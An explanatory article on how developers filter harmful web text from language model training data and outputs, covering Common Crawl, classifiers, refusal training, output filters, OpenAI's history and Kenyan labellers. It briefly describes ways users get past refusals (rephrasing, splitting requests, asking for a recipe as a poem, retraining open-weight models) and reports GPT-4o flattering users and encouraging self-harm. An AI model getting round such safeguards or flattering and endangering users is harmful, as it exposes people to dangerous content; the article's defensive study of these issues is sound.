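# Filtering training data or filtering outputs: how language model developers handle harmful text from the web

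## Where text can be filtered in the making of a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, where some pages contain hate speech, pornography, people's private details or instructions for making weapons. Developers can remove this material before training, or leave it in and try to keep the finished product from repeating it to users, and many do some of both.

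A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A current model learns from trillions of them, far more text than any staff could read, so software does nearly all of the sorting.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by more than 100 experts, divides the work into stages: developers collect and clean the data, train the model on it, adjust the model's behaviour, join it to other software, release the product, and then monitor and update it. The main training stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across the whole corpus. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model can continue any text it is given but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training, a shorter stage, uses examples and ratings to train it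 to answer questions. Deployment makes the model available to users.

Suppose someone posts instructions on an obscure chemistry forum for making a nerve agent. The explanation is clear, the spelling is good, and the page contains no swear words.

### Before pretraining

The page's most likely route into a training set is through Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected web pages into a free archive since 2008. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for the Mozilla Foundation, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had been trained on some version of the archive. The archive supplied more than 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI made ChatGPT. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) still describes the archive as central to most AI training.

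Common Crawl could drop the forum page, but it does not remove pages for being hateful or dangerous. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech in a country would want it included, and that classifying content is up to whoever uses the data.

The developer's first chance to stop the page is input filtering, which means removing or altering text before pretraining. The simplest tool is a blocklist, which excludes any page containing a listed word, name or web address. A list of obscenities would miss the forum page. Adding the name of the nerve agent would exclude it, along with an encyclopedia article on the agent and a news report of an attack with it.

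A less crude tool is a classifier, a model that scores each text for some category, such as weapons information. The developer removes texts that score above a chosen threshold. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried both kinds of tool at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least computation measured how densely a document used names from a list. The method that did best on their artificial test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large commercial model, to classify each text. Running it over the whole corpus would have taken too much computation, so they scanned the corpus with a much smaller model they had trained for the purpose.

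A filter can remove part of a page instead of the whole page. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers also redact passages, such as those containing sensitive personal information. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens. Using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they found that filtering tokens suppressed the unwanted knowledge as well as filtering documents did, with less damage to the model's other knowledge.

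### Quality filters and harm filters

The harm filters described so far remove text because of what it says. Most cleaning of web text is instead done by quality filters, which remove text that would teach a model little, such as navigation menus, error messages, spam and repeated passages. Some are simple rules, like keeping only lines that end in a punctuation mark. Others are classifiers that keep pages resembling a trusted source such as Wikipedia. The nerve-agent page would probably pass either kind of filter, because it has full sentences and an orderly explanation.

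Some developers build separate filters for quality and harm. The pipeline in *JT-Safe* (2025) uses one model to grade text as high, medium or low quality and another to remove pornography, political text, illegal content and advertising. Which filter a category belongs to depends partly on the developer. Advertising could as easily count as poor quality, and many developers would not treat political text as harmful at all.

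"Unfiltered" usually means "not filtered for harm", since developers do not train language models on the raw web. Baack reports that nobody trains a model of this kind on Common Crawl as it stands, because it contains too much that developers do not want, and that most developers use a cleaned version published by someone else. The cleaning in the popular versions often targets boilerplate and pornography and leaves in much other objectionable material. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining still relies on simple rules that remove a small amount of harmful content, by web address or by profanity. Chen and colleagues use "unfiltered" in roughly this sense for their comparison corpus, from which they had not removed weapons text.

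Filtering practices vary, and some are changing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that several leading developers had by then spoken publicly of filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but such filtering can be narrow. Beam's developers list duplicates, personal data and sexual content among the things they removed, but they name no category that would cover a recipe for a nerve agent. They leave detection tailored to individual harms for future training.

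Developers also have reasons to keep some harmful text. BlueDot, which publishes introductory material on AI safety, suggests that a model trained on a lot of misinformation may be better at recognising and criticising it.

### After pretraining

If the forum page gets through, the model learns to predict its tokens a little better during pretraining by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers can't then simply delete the page from the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Researchers have tried to remove it with a family of methods called unlearning. But *Second Key Update* (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the previous edition of the International AI Safety Report, cites research in which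 further training on fewer than 100 examples reversed the effects of such methods.

At this stage, developers mostly use refusal training. They show the model requests for nerve agents paired with polite refusals, or have people rate its answers and reward the ones that decline. This changes what the model does with the knowledge but doesn't remove it. Refusal training works on most plain requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users can still sometimes get the harmful answer by rephrasing a request or breaking it into harmless-looking steps.

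Once a model is deployed, developers can add checks outside it. Prompt filtering examines the user's request before the model answers it. Output filtering examines the answer and can block or replace it before the user sees it. Anthropic says it runs classifiers in real time on both requests and answers to catch those about weapons. A filter can also send a query to a different model instead of blocking it. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a query that sets off the biology filter goes to a less capable model.

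These classifiers are similar to the ones that clean training data, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and AI safety called the Columbia Convening, discusses them together. In practice, they differ in speed. The proceedings suggest that a developer might run a small classifier of about one billion parameters on live traffic and a slower one of 27 billion on stored data.

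A user may still get around all of these safeguards, for example by asking for the recipe in the form of a poem. The developer can respond with a patch, a narrow fix for one known failure, such as adding a phrase to a blocklist or a line to the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. If a new version of the model misbehaves more widely, the developer can withdraw it. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI did this in 2025 when outside testers found that an April update of its model GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

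All the checks at deployment depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine without a filter. They can also train it further until it stops refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Filtering the training data matters more for models like this because it is the only one of these safeguards that a user cannot simply switch off or decline to install.

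### Counting a filter's mistakes

A filter can go wrong by removing something harmless or by letting something harmful through. Three measures describe how often it does so, and they are easy to confuse. Take an invented set of 10,000 documents, 100 of them harmful, and a filter that sorts them like this:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

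Recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents that it removes, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful, here 80 out of 179, or about 45%.

More than half of the documents this filter removed were harmless, even though its false positive rate was only 1%. Harmful documents are rare, so 1% of the harmless documents outnumbered the harmful ones it caught. If half of the set were harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of nearly 99%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how common harmful material was in the test.

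Lowering the threshold score removes more harmful documents but also more harmless ones. The number of errors of both kinds also grows with the corpus. At the rates in the table, filtering one billion documents would remove 9.9 million harmless ones and keep two million harmful ones.

On a live product, false positives affect people with ordinary questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that cut switches to the weaker model on biology queries by about 85% in the company's tests, mostly to spare users asking about lab results or symptoms. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. The 85% figure measures the drop in all flagged queries, harmful and harmless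 together, so it is not a false positive rate and cannot by itself show whether recall also fell.

### Acting once or acting every time

Input filtering happens once, before anyone knows who will use the model or for what, yet harm often depends on the use. The same virology can help to design a vaccine or a pathogen, and a filter cannot determine from the document alone how someone will use it. A developer may also learn only at the end of a long training run that the filtering failed, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch, as Casper and colleagues point out. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call experiments with pretraining data expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. They also rank careful filtering of that data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an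 open-weight model.

Output filtering has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses to training data filtering. Developers can adjust the filter after seeing how people use the product, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within months of its release. However, the filter needs extra computing power for each response it checks, some attacks get past it, and the model still retains whatever it learned.

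If a developer discovers after release that the training-data filter missed a page with a nerve-agent recipe, it can pretrain the model again or rely on later checks to catch the recipe. The developer can adjust an output filter the same day, but has to run it on every answer for as long as the product is in use.

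## How developers came to rely on filtering outputs, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 without a filter on its outputs. By the end of 2022, the company was running a separate classifier on conversations with ChatGPT. Workers in Kenya had helped train the classifier by reading and labelling graphic descriptions of abuse. Most of what outsiders know about how developers came to filter outputs concerns OpenAI, which published much more about its early models than its later ones.

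### GPT-2 and the pages Reddit users liked

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) considered training GPT-2 on Common Crawl but found the quality of the text too poor. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* they explain that they wanted pages a person had already vetted, and that having people review a whole web crawl would have been extremely expensive. Instead, they used Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on one another's posts, and collected the pages linked from posts that had scored at least three points. This gave them about eight million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

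This was a kind of input filtering, but it selected for quality. A score of three meant that a few users had found a link interesting, useful or funny, and a link to abusive content could reach that score in a community that liked abuse. Baack raises this problem with a later dataset built the same way, noting that Reddit struggled for years to moderate such communities. GPT-2 produced conspiracy theories and hate speech, according to an online summary of *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI.

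OpenAI's main safeguard for GPT-2 was to delay releasing the full model. It worried that people would use GPT-2 for propaganda and spam, so it released a small version in February 2019, larger ones over the following months and the full model in November. After that, as with any open-weight model, OpenAI could not check what people's copies produced.

### GPT-3 and the turn to Common Crawl

OpenAI's researchers had meanwhile found that a model's performance improved smoothly and predictably as they increased its size, training data and computing power together. GPT-3, which they announced in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2.

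Web pages linked from Reddit could not supply enough text for a model as large as GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report using 570 gigabytes of text from Common Crawl, about 14 times as much as GPT-2 was trained on. This was left after a quality filter had discarded most of what they downloaded. They also removed near-duplicates, but they describe no filter for hate speech, pornography or abuse.

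Common Crawl made up about 60% of the text GPT-3 trained on. The often-repeated figure of more than 80% refers to its share of the tokens OpenAI collected. During training, the researchers drew more heavily on smaller sources they trusted, including an enlarged set of Reddit links. OpenAI still cared what the model trained on, although the summary of *Empire of AI* describes a fall in standards, in which the company added book collections of doubtful origin to its curated sources and eventually turned to Common Crawl.

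### A filter between the model and its users

From June 2020, OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an API, which let customers' software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive the reply. People could not download the model itself. In its announcement, the company said that it was hard to predict how people would use its models, and that it could respond to misuse more easily through an API than after publishing the weights. The API also let OpenAI filter the model's outputs.

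OpenAI's first filter sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe. OpenAI warned in its documentation that the filter was cautious and would flag harmless text. Latitude, an early customer, made AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the model generated sexual material about children. OpenAI's early moderation tools often blocked harmless text without solving the underlying problem, according to the summary of *Empire of AI*.

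In Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, Hao says that OpenAI wanted something better because it was trying to expand its business and realised that a model spewing racist abuse at millions of people would cause a public relations crisis. Other companies had already been through one. The Wall Street Journal's *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast episode based on Hao's reporting, recalls that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within days in 2016 after it began posting hateful remarks. A South Korean chatbot, Lee Luda, produced hate speech about LGBTQ people in 2021.

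### Labelling abuse in Kenya

To train a classifier to recognise abuse, OpenAI needed examples that people had labelled. In November 2021 it began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco with staff in Nairobi. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME investigation, gives the fullest account, drawing on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four workers. Three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some of the text came from the web, and OpenAI generated more by prompting its own models to write the worst content they could. Hao told Scientific American that this gave the workers a more varied set of examples.

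The main accounts agree that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work and that the workers received a small part of it. They differ on other figures:

| | Perrigo's documents and interviews | Company statements to Perrigo | The Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | around three dozen | none given | about 50 |
| Hourly pay | $1.32 to $2, after tax | $1.46 to $3.74, after tax (Sama) | about $1.50 to $3.75 |
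| Passages read | 150 to 250 per nine-hour shift | 70 per nine-hour shift (Sama) | possibly hundreds a day |
| Value of contracts | about $200,000 | about $150,000 (OpenAI) | none given |

The pay figures may differ partly because each source counts different jobs. Perrigo's lowest figure is for the junior labellers who made up most of the teams, and the senior workers who checked their labels could take home at most $2 an hour. Sama declined to say which jobs paid near the top of its range. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time.

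The difference in workload is harder to explain. The Wall Street Journal reports that the passages were at first no longer than two sentences and later ran to five or six paragraphs, so the pace may have changed. None of these accounts gives an exact total. Three dozen people labelling 70 passages a shift would finish about 50,000 in a month of 20 shifts, so "tens of thousands" seems low for a project that lasted several months, unless several people labelled each passage or the work came in bursts.

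The work also called for judgement. Perrigo describes a worker labelling a story that began with a rape but later made the victim's consent ambiguous. The worker asked OpenAI whether to mark it as sexual violence, and the document shows no reply.

All four workers Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. Mophat Okinyi, who labelled sexual content, said in TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT* that making the product safe had destroyed his family and his mental health.

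Sama ended the work about five months after it began, delivering its last labels in March 2022. OpenAI had also asked the company to collect sexual and violent images for a separate project. Sama told Perrigo that it withdrew after OpenAI sent further instructions covering some illegal categories. OpenAI said it had never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and blamed a miscommunication. Workers said their managers attributed the withdrawal to an earlier TIME story about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

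OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that the labels contributed to a detection tool it later built into ChatGPT, and said they also contributed to its efforts to remove toxic text from training data. The Kenyan project is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had given up on filtering training data.

### The moderation endpoint and ChatGPT

In August 2022 OpenAI released its moderation endpoint, a service that scores text for categories such as hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Customers could use it for free to check the inputs and outputs of OpenAI's models.

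ChatGPT followed on 30 November. OpenAI said at the launch that it was using the moderation system to warn about or block some unsafe content, and that it expected the system to miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. The company had also used human ratings to train the model to refuse inappropriate requests. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had found that InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained in a similar way, produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful text. The advantage disappeared without that request.

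Hao told The Wall Street Journal that ChatGPT became and stayed popular partly because it mostly did not produce awful things. The filter and the post-training could both have contributed, but she did not separate their effects. She added that OpenAI had done most of this safety work in English. Someone using ChatGPT in Swahili, the native language of one of the Kenyan labellers, might therefore see more of the material he had helped to filter out.

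### Why developers left harmful text in

Developers most often point to the volume of text. Perrigo writes that even a team of hundreds would have needed decades to read through GPT-3's training data. A rough calculation supports this. The Common Crawl portion was about 410 billion tokens, or roughly 300 billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would cover 30 million words a year, so 300 people would need about 33 years.

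A corpus the size of GPT-3's is too large to curate by hand, but a developer can still filter it for harmful text automatically. It can have people label a sample and train a classifier on their labels, as OpenAI did for its outputs, under contracts worth at most about $200,000. Running the classifier over the whole corpus would add to the cost, and the classifier would make mistakes.

Some people argue that a model needs to see toxic text to recognise and avoid it. Baack answers that, if this is true, developers should mark the toxic passages in the training data instead of deleting them. Marking them would take much the same detection work as deleting them, so the argument does not justify leaving the text unexamined.

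OpenAI cited uncertainty about future uses as a reason to keep control of GPT-3 after release, and Common Crawl cites it as a reason to keep hateful pages in its archive. Developers of general-purpose models face the same uncertainty when they filter a corpus.

Once GPT-3 and its successors had been trained on the Common Crawl archive, developers who wanted to compare their own models with them also had a reason to use it. BigScience, an international research project that ran from 2021 to 2022, set out to build a more open model than the large companies were offering. Its organisers still included a filtered version of Common Crawl, because leaving it out might have made comparisons with earlier models invalid.

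### Filtering later or collecting less

In a mid-2023 interview for Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Common Crawl's director said that removing pages from the archive was the wrong way to change what a language model does, and that such changes belonged "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

The remark is clearer about Common Crawl's duties than about developers' duties. The director was arguing that machines should be free to read what people can read, and that researchers should have easy access to a copy of whatever is on the web. For an archive, the point of use could be when a developer downloads pages and decides which to train on, so a developer could filter heavily before pretraining and still be following this advice. But the director was talking about changing a model's behaviour, which suggests checks on the finished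 product.

Common Crawl has not always followed its principle. In 2011 it doubted whether it should remove spam, since people building spam filters need examples of it. It now tries to keep spam out, and its staff intervene manually when a network of junk pages traps the crawler. Baack reports that they intervene manually only for spam. Common Crawl had one employee around the time OpenAI published GPT-3, so it could hardly have reviewed pages for hate speech.

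Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) thought developers were collecting too much text. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* they argued that a huge crawl is not necessarily diverse, because some groups write far more of the web than others. A huge crawl may also be too large to document, which makes its problems hard to find and correct. They proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much text as that budget would let them document.

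"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) proposed that people choose what goes into a corpus instead of taking in the web and deleting the bad parts. It also warned that deleting pages for containing words on a list of sexual terms could remove what LGBTQ people write about themselves.

Google, where Gebru helped lead research on AI ethics, demanded that she withdraw the paper before publication. She left the company in December 2020. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. According to the summary of *Empire of AI*, rivalry with OpenAI influenced Google's response, because the paper criticised the strategy both companies were pursuing.

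A corpus that people could document thoroughly would have been much smaller than GPT-3's. Developers did use carefully chosen sources such as Wikipedia and collections of books, but Baack found that most considered these too small and too uniform to give the performance they wanted. Developers therefore disagreed with Bender and Gebru partly about whether that performance justified using a corpus too large to document thoroughly.

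Hao also traces the problem to scale. In an interview with The Intercept (2026), she says that people associate AI with systems that need massive amounts of data because of choices OpenAI made. According to The Nation's review of her book (2025), she blames the company's problems on its pursuit of scale. In her account, building ever larger models led OpenAI to accept worse data, so people were needed to clean up the results. She told Brodsky, in *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, that even OpenAI does not always know what its training sets contain, because they are too large to audit by hand.

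The order of events fits this account, but two models complicate it. GPT-2's corpus was a small fraction of the size of GPT-3's and consisted of pages that people had recommended, yet the model still produced hate speech. OpenAI would probably have needed some check on outputs before selling a product based on GPT-2 as well. Brodsky presents BigScience's model, BLOOM, as an example of the careful, documented approach that the industry neglected, but its training data included text from Common Crawl.

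### Whether control moved from inputs to outputs

According to the summary of *Empire of AI*, OpenAI shifted from controlling training inputs to controlling outputs. The second part of this account, the move to controlling outputs, is well documented. OpenAI had no output filter for GPT-2, added one for GPT-3 and built a better one by the time it launched ChatGPT.

The evidence that OpenAI stopped controlling what went into its training data is much weaker. The Reddit selection for GPT-2 and the quality filter for GPT-3 were both ways of finding well-written text, so OpenAI had little filtering for harm to abandon. The same summary reports that OpenAI's plans in 2021 included data filtering as one way to get more from its computing power. In 2022 the company removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2. The GPT-4 system card, a safety document published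 in March 2023, reports that OpenAI used classifiers and a word list to find documents likely to contain inappropriate erotic text and removed them before pretraining. As far as its publications show, OpenAI was filtering more of its training text for harm in 2023 than it had in 2019.

OpenAI therefore added output filters to the input filters it already had. Hao's interpretation that scale made the company dependent on output filters is plausible, because the corpus grew much faster than anyone's ability to inspect it. OpenAI described the two methods as complementary. It told Perrigo that classifying and filtering harmful material was a necessary step both for reducing violent and sexual content in training data and for building tools to detect such content.

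Outsiders cannot measure how much OpenAI relied on filtering training data and how much on filtering outputs. The GPT-4 system card does not say how much erotic text OpenAI removed or how much remained, and the company cited competition among its reasons for not disclosing what else was in the training data.

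## Turning a web crawl into a training corpus

Developers who start from Common Crawl discard most of it before training. They extract the text from each page, keep the languages they want, use simple rules to remove junk, remove duplicates, and often use a classifier to choose among the remaining pages. Nearly all of this is quality filtering, but it also affects how much harmful text a model learns from, because some steps happen to remove harmful pages along with the junk and others leave them in.

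### How Common Crawl chooses pages

The archive is already a selection of the web. In August 2023 Common Crawl's database held about 25 billion known addresses, and each monthly crawl fetched three to five billion pages. The organisation's main crawl engineer explained to Baack how it chooses which addresses to crawl.

The main criterion is harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily someone can reach a website by following links from other websites. For a website x, the score is

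H(x) = the sum, over every other website y, of 1 / d(y, x)

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links it takes to get from y to x. If three websites link to x directly and four more lead to it in two steps, x scores 3 + 4 × ½ = 5. It makes no difference how important the linking websites are. In PageRank, Google's measure, a link from an important page counts for more. Common Crawl chose harmonic centrality because it considers it better at avoiding spam.

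A website's score affects whether Common Crawl visits it in a given month and how many of its pages the crawler fetches. Addresses the crawler has not visited for some time get extra points, but about half of each crawl still consists of addresses it has fetched before. Wikipedia always scores high enough to be included, but no crawl contains all of its pages.

The method misses good pages that few other pages link to. Baack points out that this makes websites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to appear. The crawler runs from the United States, so a website that offers several languages may send it the English version. Some large websites, including Facebook and the New York Times, tell the crawler not to visit most or all of their pages.

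The nerve-agent page on its obscure chemistry forum would be less likely to enter the archive than a page on a popular site, but only because of its links. Common Crawl could collect more such low-ranked pages. Its director told Baack that a crawl ten times as large would contain more junk, which users would have to filter out.

### Extracting the text

Common Crawl stores each page as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. It also offers plain-text versions, which the developers of several early datasets used. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, found that these versions still contained menus and advertisements. To build RefinedWeb, a dataset of about five trillion tokens for the Falcon models, they instead ran the HTML through an extractor, a program that picks out the main text.

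Three extractors are widely used. JusText cuts a page into blocks and keeps or drops each one according to its length, share of links and number of common words. Trafilatura, which Penedo and colleagues used, also follows rules but is designed to keep lists, tables and comments. Resiliparse has simpler rules and runs faster.

Dataset builders have usually applied one extractor to every page, since models trained on different extractors' outputs get similar scores on general tests. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran all three extractors on the same pages and applied identical filters to the results. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, 61% passed with only one. Whether a page passes can therefore depend on which extractor processed it.

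Combining the extractors recovers many of these pages. In one set of experiments, it raised the yield by 47%, from 193 billion tokens with resiliparse alone to 283 billion. The study's largest gain, 71%, also required looser quality thresholds for two of the extractors, and another round of removing duplicates would reduce it to 58%. On the study's main set of tests, models trained on the combined data had the same average score as those trained on resiliparse data alone. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, models trained on the largest combined dataset scored 50.8, compared with 52.9 for resiliparse alone, a gap that may be noise between training runs.

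Extractors also lose material inside the pages they keep. JusText generally drops tables, and trafilatura sometimes keeps a table's outline but loses the cell contents. Li and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on data, a fifth of which came from pages with tables. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the model trained on resiliparse's text scored 11.9 points, compared with 3.7 for trafilatura's and 1.6 for jusText's. A model trained without those pages scored 1.1, so jusText had removed nearly everything in them that helped with the task.

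An extractor that recovers more of the web will also recover more of its harmful pages. The Decoder's *Current language model training leaves large parts of the internet on the table* notes that the study it covers warns of this and of recovering more copyrighted text.

### Detecting the language

Most large open datasets are in English, so their developers run a classifier that estimates the language of each page. They usually use fastText, a small, fast program that looks at short sequences of characters or words. Penedo and colleagues dropped pages whose most likely language scored below 0.65, which they found usually contained no natural text, and then kept only the English pages.

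Developers have set very different thresholds for classifying a page as English. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports that C4, Google's cleaned version of Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, required a probability of at least 0.99. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, gives a threshold of 0.5. The two projects used different classifiers, so the numbers are not directly comparable. *AboutMe* (2024), a study of how filters treat web pages depending on how their creators describe themselves, found that fastText's scores are spread fairly gradually, while other language classifiers mostly give very high or very low scores. Moving the threshold therefore matters more with fastText.

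Filtering by language is one of the largest cuts for an English corpus. Dolma's developers removed about 62% of the web text, by size, at this step. For a corpus in another language, the filter removes almost all of the text. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small model intended mainly for German, reports that only 19 million of the 2.3 billion pages in a single crawl (0.83%) passed the language filter, and 3.7 million remained after quality filtering.

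A language classifier may reject a page that mixes two languages because the page scores too low in both. It may also reject a short post full of slang or names. Developers rarely report how many pages they lose this way, because counting them would require people to check a sample of the rejected pages.

### Rules against junk

Many of the remaining pages are error messages, keyword lists or machine-generated spam. Developers remove them with rules that a computer can apply quickly. One common rule rejects a document if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short runs of words repeat. Another requires at least two occurrences of common English words (stop words) from a list of eight that includes "the", "of" and "with". Other rules limit a document's length or its ratio of symbols to words.

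C4's developers deleted lines that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark. They then dropped documents that had fewer than five sentences or contained any word from a list of obscenities. Penedo and colleagues deleted lines such as "3 likes" and navigation buttons, and dropped the whole document if such lines made up more than 5% of it.

Such rules can remove text worth keeping. A song with a long chorus can fail a repetition rule. C4's punctuation rule can remove the list of ingredients from a recipe, and it would remove most of the lines from many poems. Penedo and colleagues warn that rules written for English can remove too much when developers apply them unchanged to other languages.

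*Nemotron-CC* (2024) offers better evidence that the rules discard useful text. Its developers turned the rules off for pages that quality classifiers had scored highly. This gave them more text, and the models they trained on it were just as accurate.

Developers also reject pages by web address, one of the few kinds of harm filter in a standard pipeline. RefinedWeb's developers blocked 4.6 million domains, mostly fraudulent, pornographic, violent or related to gambling, and scored addresses for suspicious words. They found that widely used blocklists wrongly included popular blogging platforms and pop culture websites. They avoided blocking pages for words in the text, since that can easily remove medical and legal pages. However, an address filter would miss hate speech on an ordinary forum, even if it caught the same words on a website known for hate speech.

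### Removing duplicates

The same text often appears many times in a crawl. Common Crawl may have fetched a page in several months, and people copy articles, licences and advertisements between websites. Training on many copies makes a model more likely to memorise the text. Penedo and colleagues cite research in which a hundred copies harmed a model with one billion parameters, while a few could have a disproportionate effect on a model with 175 billion.

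Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, developers commonly use a method called MinHash, which works like this:

1. A program breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words.
2. It converts each run into a number, using a function that always gives the same number for the same words, and keeps only the smallest number.
3. It repeats this with many different functions, which produces a short list of numbers for each document.
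4. It compares the lists and removes a document if its list is too similar to another's.

For each function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. If they have 100 distinct runs in total and share 80, about 80% of the numbers on their lists will match. The program can therefore estimate how similar two long documents are without comparing them word by word.

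How much text deduplication removes depends on the method and on earlier processing. Penedo and colleagues report removal rates of about 10% for GPT-3's data, 26% for The Pile, an open corpus from the research group EleutherAI, and 50% for RefinedWeb, where they also searched for exact repeated passages. *Dolma* reports removing 53% by looking only for repeated web addresses, which fits how often Common Crawl revisits the same pages.

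MinHash is especially good at finding documents that share a template and differ in a few details. Sometimes those details matter, as with two drug leaflets that give different doses. Removing duplicates can also reduce the influence of harmful text. If people have pasted the same conspiracy theory onto a thousand websites, deduplication might leave one copy in the corpus instead of a thousand.

### Choosing pages with a classifier

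Penedo and colleagues stopped there because they feared that using classifiers to judge quality could add bias. Many other developers go on to train a classifier on text they consider good, then use it to score the rest.

OpenAI did this for GPT-3. The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* describes a classifier that learned to distinguish Wikipedia, web books and pages linked from Reddit from unfiltered Common Crawl pages. It gave each document a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for documents that looked more like the trusted sources. OpenAI then kept a document if

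a random draw from a Pareto distribution with α = 9 > 1 − score

The random draw let OpenAI take mostly documents with high scores while still including some that looked unlike its trusted sources.

The name of the distribution can mislead. A classical Pareto distribution in its standard form starts at 1, so every draw would be large enough and the rule would keep practically everything. But OpenAI used a function from the software library NumPy that draws from a shifted version starting at 0, also called the Lomax distribution. The chance that such a draw exceeds x is (1 + x) to the power −α. Putting 1 − score in place of x gives

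chance of keeping a document = (2 − score)^−α

The table shows what this means for OpenAI's value of α and for the lower value EleutherAI chose when it copied the rule for The Pile.

| Score | Chance of keeping, α = 9 | Chance of keeping, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 42% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 15% |

With α = 9, the rule discards more than half of the documents that score 0.9 and keeps about three in every thousand that score 0.1. *AboutMe* found that classifiers of this kind give most Common Crawl pages low scores, so even that small fraction can amount to many documents.

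The value of α depends partly on how much text a developer needs. *The Pile* (2021) reports that α = 9 would have kept 6.0% of its sample and α = 3 kept 23.9%. EleutherAI chose 3 to get a corpus of the size it wanted. A developer that needs less text could therefore reject a page that another developer would keep.

OpenAI reduced the influence of Common Crawl again during training. The archive made up 82% of the tokens OpenAI had collected but had a sampling weight of 60%, so it supplied about 180 billion of the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 trained on. That is 44% of the filtered Common Crawl text, whereas the model trained on the Wikipedia text 3.4 times on average.

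### Whose writing the GPT-3 filter favours

A classifier trained to recognise Wikipedia, books and popular web pages may favour the people who write them. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested this with student newspapers. OpenAI had not released its classifier, so the researchers built a replica from its description and ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high schools. They then matched each school with census data on its area.

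Larger schools and schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores on average. Each difference was modest once the researchers had accounted for the others. An increase of 17 percentage points in the share of local adults with degrees was associated with an increase of one percentage point in a school's average score, as was a doubling of home values. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

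A small difference in score can still matter because, under OpenAI's formula above, the chance of keeping a document rises steeply with its score. A document scoring 0.6 is nearly twice as likely to be kept as one scoring 0.5. Raising a document's score from 0.30 to 0.31 increases its chance by about 5%, from 0.84% to 0.89%.

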